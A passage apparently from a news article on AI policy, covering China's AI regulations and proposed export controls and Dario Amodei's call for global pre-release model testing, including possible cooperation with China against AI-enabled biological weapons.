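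China regulates AI heavily, but Graham Webster of Stanford told The Next Web that its rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October could eventually stop some releases, though in their current form they would allow most.

No government can set the delay alone, because a capable developer elsewhere can make a model public. Amodei therefore wants testing to be global and to include China. He thinks limited cooperation on AI-enabled biological weapons may be possible, since preventing them is in China's interest too. An agreement would also be most valuable in biology, because defences there take much longer to put in place than any recent delay has lasted.
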